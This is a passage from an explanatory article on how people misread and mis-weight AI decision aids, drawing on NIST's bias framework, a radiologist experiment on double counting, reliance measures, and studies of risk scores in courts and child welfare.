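# Human-cognitive bias in AI-assisted decisions: how people interpret output, assume purposes and fill gaps

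## What is human-cognitive bias in the use of AI?

Human-cognitive bias is systematic error in how people understand an AI system and what it shows them. The term comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement and technical standards, which distinguishes it from errors in a system's data or code. It matters most for decision aids, systems whose output informs a person's decision. The output can be a score, a label, an alert, a recommendation, an explanation or a written answer. A judge who reads a risk score before a bail hearing is using a decision aid, and so is someone who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor.

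Suppose a worker on a child-protection hotline takes a call from a neighbour, who reports that two small children are often alone in the evening. The worker enters the family's names, and her screen shows a risk score of 14 out of 20. She still has to decide whether to send an investigator.

Even when the software works exactly as its developers intended, she can misinterpret its score. She must decide what the number means. It could be a 70 per cent chance of something, or it could be a rank. If the developers sorted all families into twenty equal bands, about 65 per cent of families would score lower than this one, but the chance of harm might still be only a few per cent, because serious harm is rare. She must also decide what the tool predicts, which might be injury to a child, another call to the hotline, or a court order that places the child in foster care. She has to account for what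 the tool had no data on, such as the grandmother who moved in last month or the family's years in another state. She may not know whether the score already includes the call itself. If she wrongly assumes that it does, she will give the neighbour's report too little weight, and the opposite mistake will lead her to count the report twice.

### NIST's definition and its three categories

The definition comes from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, released on January 26, 2023. Section 3.7, in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), links human-cognitive biases to how individuals or groups perceive information from an AI system when they make a decision or "fill in missing information", and to "how humans think about purposes and functions of an AI system". The hotline worker does all of this within a minute or so. NIST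 finds these biases in the design, implementation, operation and maintenance of AI, so the definition also covers a developer who misjudges how hotline staff will read a score.

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published ten months earlier as NIST Special Publication 1270, contains an earlier version of the wording and calls these biases simply "human". Drawing on a literature review, a workshop and public comments, it describes how people perceive information, including automated output, when they make a decision or fill in what they do not know. It lacks the later clause about purposes and functions, which is a useful addition because a person can read a score correctly as a number and still be mistaken about what it predicts.

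Both documents distinguish human bias from systemic bias and from computational and statistical bias. Systemic bias comes from the procedures and norms of institutions, which can favour some social groups over others even when everyone involved is just following the rules. Computational and statistical bias comes from systematic error in data and algorithms, often because a sample does not represent the population. NIST gave an example of each category when it announced the 2022 publication. An institution that discriminates against people because of their race shows systemic bias, and software trained on a dataset with too few members of one gender or ethnic group shows computational bias. Authorities show human bias when they let a person's neighbourhood influence how likely they think it is that the person committed a crime. They lack the fact they need and use an available one instead,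 which can happen without a computer.

All three categories of bias can occur in a single case. If officials have long investigated poor families more often than rich ones, the county's records will reflect that. A model trained on those records may also predict badly for groups that rarely appear in them. The worker may then treat the resulting score as proof. Better data would help with the first two problems but not the third, and interpreting the score correctly would not remove the skew in it.

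NIST is now replacing the framework. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the notice at the top of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0.

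### Bias without prejudice

NIST's use of "bias" is closer to the statistical meaning, a distortion that runs in a consistent direction, than to the everyday meaning, prejudice. Random errors, such as reading some scores too high and others too low, balance out on average. A worker who takes every score for a percentage is biased in the statistical sense, and her colleagues will probably make the same error if the screen makes that reading likely. NIST states that all three categories can occur without prejudice, partiality or any intent to discriminate, though prejudice is one possible cause.

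Many of these errors begin as heuristics, or mental shortcuts. Schwartz and colleagues call heuristics adaptive because they simplify complicated judgments and often give a good enough answer. A worker who has forty calls to get through and has watched the score agree with her most experienced colleagues for months has a decent reason to rely on it. The same habit will fail her when a family's records are out of date, because she relies on the score without checking it.

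### Six biases in the reading of output

The 2022 publication lists about two dozen human biases, some found in individuals and others in groups. Six of the individual biases directly concern what people do with AI output.

Anchoring bias is the tendency to stay too close to the first value one sees. Suppose the hotline worker would have given the family a 6 on the same scale based on the call alone. Instead, she sees the 14 first, thinks of several reasons why it is too high, and works her way down to 11. Her reasons may all be good, but the adjustment is too small. Schwartz and colleagues treat the pull of the top result in a ranked list as a form of the same bias, so it applies to search results and shortlists of job applicants as well as to numbers.

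Automation complacency has a looser definition. The glossary applies it both to people who rely too much on an automated system and to people whose own skills fade as a result, with spellcheckers as the example. Elsewhere, Schwartz and colleagues use the term for experts who hand an uncomfortable, subjective judgment to a system because they presume that it is objective. They connect this with the McNamara fallacy, the belief that quantitative information is worth more than any other kind. A tired worker can trust a score of 14 more than the hesitation in a caller's voice, even if the hesitation is better evidence. Schwartz and colleagues add that experts may unknowingly use a system's apparent objectivity as cover for biases they already had.

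Confirmation bias is the preference for information that agrees with what one already believes, and it affects what people look for, how they interpret it and what they remember. The glossary illustrates it with experiments by the psychologist Peter Wason, whose participants had to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers. They overwhelmingly tested sets that fitted the rule they had in mind, a strategy that can leave a wrong guess undetected. Someone who suspects "even numbers that rise by two" and tries 20, 22, 24 will be told yes even if the real rule is only "rising numbers". Similarly, a worker who already suspects a family may open the old complaints that support her suspicion and skip the ones that investigators dismissed.

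Interpretation bias and selective adherence also start from existing beliefs, but they affect how people read and use the output itself. Schwartz and colleagues define interpretation bias as reading algorithmic output according to one's own internalised views. For example, one worker may read a score of 14 as high, while a colleague with a kinder opinion of the family reads it as well short of 20. Selective adherence means adopting advice when it matches one's beliefs and stereotypes, and otherwise setting it aside. A worker who does this accepts some output and rejects some, so her overall record may look balanced, and only a comparison across types of family would expose the pattern.

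Mode confusion is a more mechanical error, in which a person mistakes one mode of an interface for another and takes an action that would have been correct in the mode she thinks she is in. Schwartz and colleagues blame it for many deadly accidents as well as everyday mistakes. A hotline screen that can show a score for either one child or the whole household could easily cause it. So could a chat assistant that sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers from its training data alone, if the two kinds of answer look alike.

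These definitions come from separate bodies of research, so it is not surprising that they overlap. One can rarely tell from a single decision which bias produced it. The worker who settled on 11 may have anchored on the 14, or she may have deferred to the tool because she presumed it was objective. Telling the two apart takes an experiment. Researchers could, for instance, show some workers the score before they form a view and others afterwards, and vary whether the number appears to come from a computer.

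### Why awareness and human control are not enough

Schwartz and colleagues doubt that these biases can be fixed by warning people about them or by insisting that a human make the final decision. Because heuristics and biases are mostly implicit, they write, "simply increasing awareness of bias does not ensure control over it". A worker trained on anchoring still sees the 14 before she has thought about the case, and she cannot tell how much it influenced her.

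Schwartz and colleagues doubt how much control people gain from having a human in the loop, a person who supplies judgment or approval at some point in an automated process. Those who set up such arrangements tend to assume that this person will prevent harm, but the person has biases too. The overseer is often an expert in medicine or social work who did not help build the system and was not trained to govern it, and who may lack a common vocabulary with the developers. Developers may also presume that the experts' methods are better validated than they really are. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that human overseers fall short of expectations without substantial support from an organisation's procedures and culture, which has consequences for the many laws that require human oversight.

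This judgment comes from a review of other people's research. The review acknowledges that its evidence is limited because most academic work on people and automated systems predates the wide use of machine learning. It supports keeping a human in the loop as one of the measures that help to reduce bias, but objects to treating it as sufficient.

### Reliance and its errors

NIST's glossary has no entry for reliance, so the terms for measuring these errors have to come from broader research on automation. Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the output. It is separate from trust, which here means what people say about a system. A worker may say in a survey that she distrusts the score and still follow it on nearly every call.

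Over-reliance means following wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Over-reliance can take two forms: acting on wrong output (a commission error) and missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). If the hotline tool converts its score into a recommendation to either investigate or close the case, four outcomes are possible.

| | The worker follows the output | The worker rejects the output |
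|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Correct decision. The tool recommends a visit to a child in danger, and she sends an investigator. | Under-reliance. The tool recommends the same visit, and she closes the case. |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance. She sends an investigator to a safe family because the tool recommended it (commission error), or she closes a dangerous case because the tool raised no flag (omission error). | Correct decision. The tool recommends a visit to a safe family, and she closes the case. |

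The words in the table describe single events, not the tendencies behind them. Experiments have found two such tendencies. Automation bias is giving automated output more weight than it merits, and algorithm aversion is preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs as well or better.

Real decisions are hard to sort into the table because a risk score for one family, unlike a recommendation, usually can't be called right or wrong. If thirty of every hundred families who score 14 have the outcome the tool predicts, the score was not mistaken about the other seventy. Researchers therefore need a set of cases with known answers, or enough cases to compare the scores with what happened. The worker has neither when she takes a call, and the county may never learn what happened to the children in the calls she closes.

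How often staff agree with a system does not show how well they judge its recommendations. Suppose a tool's recommendation is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two workers each follow it in 80 cases, an agreement rate of 80 per cent. The first follows all the right recommendations and rejects all the wrong ones, so every decision is correct. The second follows the 20 wrong recommendations and 60 of the right ones, and rejects the other 20 right ones. She decides only 60 cases correctly, compared with the 80 she would have got right by always following the tool.

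## How do people combine a system's output with what they already know?

To judge whether someone gave a decision aid too much or too little weight, researchers need a standard for the right weight, which probability theory supplies. Suppose a doctor forms an opinion about a chest X-ray and then sees an AI's reading of it. Researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability she should arrive at, then compare it with the one she reports.

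### Bayes' rule as a benchmark

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A disease that one patient in ten has starts at odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up in patients with the disease than in patients without it:

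*odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 9, and the AI's reading is six times as common among patients with the disease as among patients without it. That reading alone raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. The doctor's own reading multiplies the odds by 4, which alone gives 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. If the two readings were independent, she could multiply by both factors and get 24 to 9, or 73 per cent.

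The doctor's and the AI's readings are unlikely to be independent, because both come from the same X-ray. If the doctor mistakes a harmless shadow for disease, the AI may well make the same error, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a blood test with the same likelihood ratio would be. Suppose the two readings together multiply the odds of disease by only 8. Odds of 1 to 9 then become 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent. The AI's reading would multiply the odds by 6 for someone who had not seen the X-ray, but it multiplies them by only 2 for the doctor, who has already counted her own reading.

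Extra information cannot, on average, worsen the decisions of a person who updates correctly, because she changes her decision only when the information makes another choice better in expectation. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose probability of disease is above 50 per cent, and she puts one patient's probability at 31 per cent before seeing the AI's reading. She will treat only if the reading raises her estimate above 50 per cent, and treatment is the better choice on average for patients with such readings. Her results over all possible readings are therefore at least as good as they would be without the AI, though she can still be unlucky with a particular patient. The argument assumes that she knows how reliable the AI is and how far its evidence overlaps with hers.

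Researchers can use this argument as a test. If people's decisions get worse across a whole range of AI output, those people started from wrong beliefs, updated them incorrectly, or both.

### Wrong weights and double counting

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe departures from the benchmark with a formula that the economist David Grether developed in the 1980s. It adds up logarithms of the odds and gives each source of information a weight:

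*log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from the person's own information)*

The person's own odds already include how common the disease is. When both weights equal 1 and the AI's ratio allows for any overlap, the formula is Bayes' rule. A weight of one half means taking the square root of a factor, so a reading worth 6 counts as about 2.4. In this model, a person shows automation bias when *b* is greater than *d*, and "automation neglect" when *b* is smaller. Someone who moves towards the output every time can still show automation neglect by not moving far enough.

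The other departure is signal dependence neglect, which means treating two readings of the same evidence as independent. It is a form of double counting and can occur with any pair of weights. The table shows both errors applied to the doctor's patient.

| How the doctor combines the readings | Odds | Probability | Decision at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own reading only | 4 to 9 | 31% | Do not treat |
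| Both readings, allowing for the overlap (correct) | 8 to 9 | 47% | Do not treat |
| Both readings at full weight, as if independent | 24 to 9 | 73% | Treat |
| Half weight on the AI, as if independent | 9.8 to 9 | 52% | Treat |
| Half weight on the AI, allowing for the overlap | 5.7 to 9 | 39% | Do not treat |

The doctor would have made the correct decision without the AI. Double counting pushes her across the threshold, even when she gives the AI only half the weight she gives her own judgment. An observer who noticed only how little she moved towards the AI might tell her to trust it more, which would make her error worse.

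Agarwal and colleagues prove that under-weighting the AI does no harm by itself, provided the person weighs her own information correctly. Her belief moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever she changes a decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. Over-weighting can do harm because it leads some people to change decisions they should have kept. Signal dependence neglect can do harm whatever weights a person uses, and can even move a belief in the wrong direction.

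Suppose 15 per cent of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 60 per cent, and then the AI shows 30 per cent. Thirty per cent is double the usual rate, so the AI's figure taken by itself is evidence for the finding, and a radiologist who treats it as independent of her own reading will raise her estimate to about 78 per cent. But if the AI normally gives much higher figures for X-rays that look this suspicious to a radiologist, 30 per cent is low for this kind of image, and she should have lowered her estimate.

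### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues looked for these errors among 227 radiologists. They recruited most through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and the rest through VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists assessed X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system.

In the experiment, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This contextual information was not available to the AI, which used only the image. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it showed a probability for each condition it covered. Radiologists used a slider to report their own probability, and said whether they would recommend treatment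 or follow-up.

The researchers needed to compare each radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI, but a person who sees a case twice may remember it, so they ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again. In the third, the remaining 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then with it. Average results were similar across the versions.

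Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers had to create a diagnostic standard. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York assessed every patient using the available clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50 per cent. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with these radiologists, who could be wrong. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the middle of the chest).

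By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of human and AI readings would have outperformed 86 per cent of them. But the AI's rank depends a good deal on who sets the standard. When the researchers replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants who had seen the clinical history, the AI outperformed only 43 per cent of the radiologists.

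The AI's predictions closed about 18 per cent of the usual gap between the radiologists' probabilities and its own, but the radiologists became no more accurate on average. With the X-ray alone, their probabilities were 0.226 away from the panel's verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to the AI increased this distance by 0.003, which was not statistically significant. Clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4 per cent. This gain was small but statistically significant, and is one reason to prompt people to consider contextual information. The AI also made the radiologists about 4 per cent slower. Bonus payments for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for the failure to improve.

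The average effect was nearly zero because gains and losses offset each other. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was intermediate. It also improved accuracy among radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and reduced it among those who would have been confident that the condition was absent. This pattern is inconsistent with correct updating.

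### What the estimated weights show

The researchers fitted the weighted formula to data from the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. In the best-fitting version, radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own and gave it a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own information. At that weight, an AI reading that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by only about 1.6.

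Under-weighting alone could not explain the losses. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by what double counting should do to each:

- In 25 per cent of assessments, it should still leave the radiologist better off with the AI. Her distance from the panel's verdict fell by 0.095.
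- In 23 per cent, it should send her in the wrong direction. The distance rose by 0.042.
- In the remaining 52 per cent, the theory allows either result. The distance rose by 0.032.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for under-weighting. Radiologists' stated probabilities did not always match how often they were right. When the researchers corrected the unassisted probabilities for this mismatch, the version with double counting still fitted best, but the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologists' own information. The difference can affect a patient's treatment. With the original weights, the doctor in the worked example would arrive at 44 per cent, close to the correct 47, because giving the AI too little weight nearly cancels the double counting. With the corrected weights, she would arrive at 64 per cent and treat. The researchers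 had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and the weights also varied between radiologists.

The formula describes what radiologists did with the AI's output but not why. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists updated badly or updated well from a wrong mental model of the AI. A radiologist who believed that the AI was weaker than it was, and that it noticed different features of the image, could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still report the same probabilities. The training covered the AI's performance, and before starting, participants had to answer a question about whether the AI used clinical history. In a survey at the end, only 16 per cent thought it inaccurate. But a radiologist could know that the AI used the same X-ray without knowing how often it made the same mistakes she did, and she could hardly learn that from the fifty sample images in the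 training. The remedy depends on the cause, because a person with a wrong mental model needs better information about the system, while a person who updates badly needs help combining what she already knows.

How well radiologists know their own reliability may also affect how much they gain from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists, this time measuring yes-or-no accuracy on 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.09 per cent without the AI and 90.61 per cent with it. Radiologists with lower unassisted accuracy gained more. Among those with similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained more, meaning those whose average confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This could be because people need to know how good their own judgment is before they can weigh it against a machine's. However, these are associations,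 and the one with calibration was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration.

### Dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI

If seeing the AI's output makes some decisions worse, a hospital might do better by showing it only for some cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to use the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the assumed cost of a missed diagnosis.

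For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case when a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take part in more cases, up to 51 per cent, mostly without the AI. This is because the AI alone is more accurate than a radiologist who has seen its prediction when it is confident that a condition is absent, and radiologists do better without the prediction when the AI is uncertain. Working together also saves no time. If radiologists updated correctly on the AI's predictions, they would work with it on far more cases once a missed diagnosis cost more than $100.

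This result is based on the accuracy the researchers observed, so it would hold even if their estimates of the weights were wrong. But the calculation deals with one finding at a time, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were seeing only certain kinds of case. Agarwal and colleagues also say the result may not carry over to generative AI. A meta-analysis of many tasks would be needed to tell whether people and AI usually do better together.

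### How researchers measure reliance

Few experiments can estimate a full Bayesian benchmark, and most use simpler measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed these measures across 22 studies. In 20 of the studies, people gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own.

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions in this way. Her first answers match the AI's on 60 questions, including 6 that both get wrong. On the other 40, the AI is right 30 times and she is right 10 times. She switches to the AI's answer on 20 of the 30 questions it got right and 5 of the 10 it got wrong.

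| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all answers | 85 of 100 (85%) | Whether the AI influenced her, and whether it was right |
| Switching rate | Switches to the AI's answer, out of initial disagreements | 25 of 40 (63%) | Whether she switched on the right questions |
| Over-reliance | Switches to wrong output, out of disagreements in which the output was wrong | 5 of 10 (50%) | Wrong output that she agreed with from the start |
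| Under-reliance | Failures to switch to right output, out of disagreements in which the output was right | 10 of 30 (33%) | Whether she had good reason to doubt the output |

*Adjust for Trust* (2025), a set of user studies with AI assistants that were right 64 or 71 per cent of the time, uses the last three measures in this form. Other researchers report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The first is how often a person adopts the output when her own answer was wrong and the output is right (20 of 30 here). The second is how often she keeps her own answer when it was right and the output is wrong (5 of 10). For yes-or-no questions, relative AI reliance is 100 per cent minus under-reliance, and relative self-reliance is 100 per cent minus over-reliance.

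Definitions of over-reliance vary. Raees and Papangelis list one that divides by all 40 disagreements, which would turn the 50 per cent in the example into 12.5 per cent. Comparing rates across studies is therefore pointless without checking what each one divides by.

These measures also provide little information about the 60 questions on which the person and the AI agreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one cannot infer reliance from such cases, because the person may have followed the AI or kept her own answer. No measure of switching counts the 6 shared errors, although they would harm a patient just as much.

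In workplaces, people often see the output before they have recorded an opinion, so researchers can measure only how often they agree with it or override it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of the AI's positive findings and 97 per cent of its negative ones. They rejected 30 per cent of the positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun to check it less carefully, and the rates can't show which. The rates also don't show how accurate the decisions were, as with the two hotline workers who had the same agreement rate. In a similar example in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations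 in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), accuracy could be anywhere from 33 to 100 per cent.

Numerical estimates call for another measure, the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)*

Someone who starts at 30, sees advice of 70 and ends at 40 has a weight of 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way to the advice. The measure does not show how far she should have moved, and it is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate. It also works poorly when both figures are probabilities based on partly separate evidence. In the worked example, the doctor started at 31 per cent and the AI's reading alone implied 40, but the correct answer was 47, higher than both. Moving to 47 gives a weight of about 1.8, which a researcher who took 1 to mean complete acceptance would wrongly call excessive.

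A deeper problem is that over-reliance and under-reliance are defined by how a decision turned out. If a system is right nine times in ten and a person follows it in the tenth case, she counts as over-reliant even if she had no way to tell that the output was wrong. This can make the results confusing. The person with 100 questions ended with 79 right answers, more than the 64 she had at the start but fewer than the AI's 84. She would have done better to follow the AI every time, yet her rate of over-reliance is higher than her rate of under-reliance.

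*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the Bayesian benchmark to separate two kinds of loss. It defines reliance as how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To measure them, the researchers calculate the best score an ideal reasoner could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did. The reliance loss is the gap between that score and the best possible score, and the discrimination loss is the gap between that score and the person's actual score. The hotline worker who followed 80 out of 100 recommendations but rejected 20 right ones had a sensible overall rate, so all of the loss was discrimination loss.

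Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, and participants needed a way to tell which answers were likely to be wrong. The benchmark is demanding because, when every question is different, the ideal reasoner in the calculation can have knowledge that nobody could have had. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

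The measures have mostly come from simple tasks. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI. The measures also depend on output being either right or wrong and on people either accepting or rejecting it, which is often not the case with generative AI. For example, a switching rate cannot be calculated for someone who keeps two paragraphs of a chatbot's answer, rewrites the third and overlooks an error in the fourth.

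## How do people read scores, labels and written answers?

People have to work out what a system's output means before they can give it the right weight. Bayes' rule requires a probability, but many decision aids show a rank, a label or a paragraph of text. Users have to convert these into probabilities themselves, and they often disagree about the result.

### Probabilities, ranks and categories

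The hotline worker could not tell whether the score of 14 was a probability or the family's rank among other families. Many tools use a third form, a category, which is a named range of scores such as "high risk".

A child can rank high for risk but still have a fairly low probability of the predicted outcome. In Douglas County, Colorado, a tool sorts children reported for abuse or neglect into bands from 1 to 20 by their risk of being placed outside their home within two years. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that children who scored 20 had a 35 per cent chance of placement, while those who scored below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance. Even children in the top band would therefore probably stay at home. A child who scores 8 has two fifths of the top score but less than a seventh of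 the top band's risk.

A label gives the reader even less information, because it leaves out the probability and the point at which "moderate" becomes "high". Courts in many parts of the United States use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that estimates whether defendants will miss a hearing or commit a new crime if released before trial. It also flags some defendants as a high risk for violence. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* analysed figures from Cook County, which includes Chicago, for October 2017 to December 2018. About 1 per cent of released defendants with the flag faced a new violent charge, compared with half of 1 per cent of those without it.

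Suppose a county with these rates releases 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the flag. About 10 people with the flag and 45 without it will face a new violent charge. The flag provides some information, since people who have it are charged at twice the rate of those who don't. But a judge who takes "high risk" to mean "more likely than not" will overestimate a flagged person's risk at least fiftyfold.

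The true danger may be somewhat higher than these rates, because they cover only people whom judges released. More than half of Cook County's "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and judges may have detained the most dangerous. The rates also vary by state, so a judge who moved from one state to another would need to read the same label differently. In Kentucky, 3 per cent of released defendants with the flag were arrested for a new violent offence. In New Jersey, which releases nearly everyone, the figure for the highest risk category was 14 per cent.

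### How court staff translate risk labels

McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, asked 309 people who work with risk labels to turn them into percentages. The participants came from 26 US states. About four fifths were probation officers, and most of the rest were judges and magistrates. Each read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The descriptions differed only in Michael's race and his risk level, which was low, moderate, high or very high. Participants estimated the chance that he would commit another crime in the following year. They also made estimates for an unnamed young person, knowing only the risk level.

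| Risk label | Michael: any new crime | Unnamed youth: any new crime | Unnamed youth: violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 55% | 73% | 57% |

The averages rose in the expected order, but individual participants' estimates varied widely. For Michael, they ranged from 0 to 50 per cent when his label was "low", and from 0 to about 90 per cent when it was "high" or "very high". Two officers could therefore accept the same report's conclusion even though one thought a new offence very probable and the other thought it impossible.

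Context also changed how people read the labels. Participants took "very high" to mean 73 per cent for the unnamed youth but only 55 per cent for Michael, perhaps because this was his first arrest. The difference may also be partly due to how the researchers asked. Participants rated the unnamed youth at all four levels, which would encourage them to spread out their answers, but they saw Michael with only one label.

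McPhee and colleagues suspect that many participants overestimated the risk, especially of violence. They could not calculate by how much, because reoffending rates for the specific categories were not available. Some participants seemed unaware that these rates were missing. Thirty-three said that reports from their local tool gave a percentage, but 18 of them worked in states whose tools have no such data.

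Participants' own estimates of Michael's risk predicted their decisions better than his risk label did. In the second part of the story, Michael tests positive for marijuana while on probation. His label had no significant direct relationship with how likely participants were to send him to a residential facility. Their estimates were significantly related to that likelihood, but only weakly. An estimate 10 percentage points higher went with a likelihood about 2 points higher. Michael was fictional, and the researchers excluded 221 people who failed questions about the details of his case. Of these, 123 failed the question about his risk level, so busy readers may absorb even less of a label than these results imply.

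Replacing labels with numbers would remove some of this ambiguity, and the format of the number may not matter much. *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias* presented risk to 246 people who work in pretrial services and courts, as either a probability or a frequency, and as the chance of either success or failure. Neither the format nor the framing affected whether they recommended release.

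### What child welfare workers said about their scores

Eiermann and colleagues obtained recordings of how people talk about a risk score when a real family is involved, which questionnaires cannot show. In Douglas County, teams of caseworkers meet to decide whether each report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation, and the county gave randomly chosen teams access to the score. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings, covering 207 reports, from soon after the county introduced the tool.

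The tool calculated its score from 460 predictors in past child welfare and public benefits records. It did not use the report under discussion, and the workers' three-hour training covered this. Teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and formed a view before they looked at the score. The screen showed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the placement rate at every point on the scale.

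In the transcripts, workers discussed the scores but never the placement rates. They found mid-scale scores frustrating, and one worker called them "useless". After a difficult discussion, one team saw an 8 and thought it matched their own indecision: "It's like, eh?" Another worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

These workers seem to have read the scale as a measure of concern with a neutral midpoint. Someone who read the 8 as a probability would have learned that the chance of placement was below 5 per cent. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers may have overlooked the chart, or that placement rates in the middle of the scale were too similar to be meaningful. If the second explanation is right, ignoring a 12 was reasonable. The workers had to either investigate or close the case, and the tool did not prescribe either choice at any score.

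Workers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, and readily accepted them when they matched the team's view. One worker said a low score after a decision to close a case "sounds about right". The researchers found no instance of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's view. When a score did not match, workers looked for faults in the tool and rarely reconsidered the case. One worker admitted that a score was surprising but added, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

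Workers departed from a score for three kinds of reasons. The first was that they thought the tool gave too much weight to the past. They argued that it would give a family with no record too low a score and a family with a long record too high a score, whatever was happening now. They closed one case with a score of 19 because the concerns about drug or alcohol use were old and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, a child had been injured in a fight with their mother, and a worker said that without the family's history the score "would be a 1".

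Second, workers thought the tool gave too much weight to particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking. They distinguished between a parent who drinks regularly and one who drives a child while drunk, and doubted that the tool could do the same.

Their third reason was missing context. Workers knew which people tend to make reliable reports, how custody arrangements worked and which families were already getting help. They justified closing four cases by saying that a social worker was already involved or that the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. In another case, they thought the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was now staying with a step-parent.

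Some of these reasons were sound. The tool did not use the current report, so a new injury could not affect the score. Others came from guesses about how the tool worked. For example, workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool had no data on those records. Several workers admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not understand what the scores meant.

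A score changed the team's decision in only two cases, both towards more intervention. In one, the team reconsidered unexplained cuts that might have been scratches because of a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team contacted the colleagues already reviewing an earlier report about the child.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant association between the scores and the decisions, which they take as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds. The transcripts are better evidence, because they show what teams thought before they saw the score. Workers who ignored the scores could still have agreed with them often, so the lack of association suggests that their judgments had little in common with the tool's predictions. This may be because the workers were deciding whether a report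 justified a visit, while the tool predicted placement over the next two years. The study covers one county in the early days of one tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. It also cannot show whether the workers were right to keep their decisions.

### "Likely" and other words for confidence

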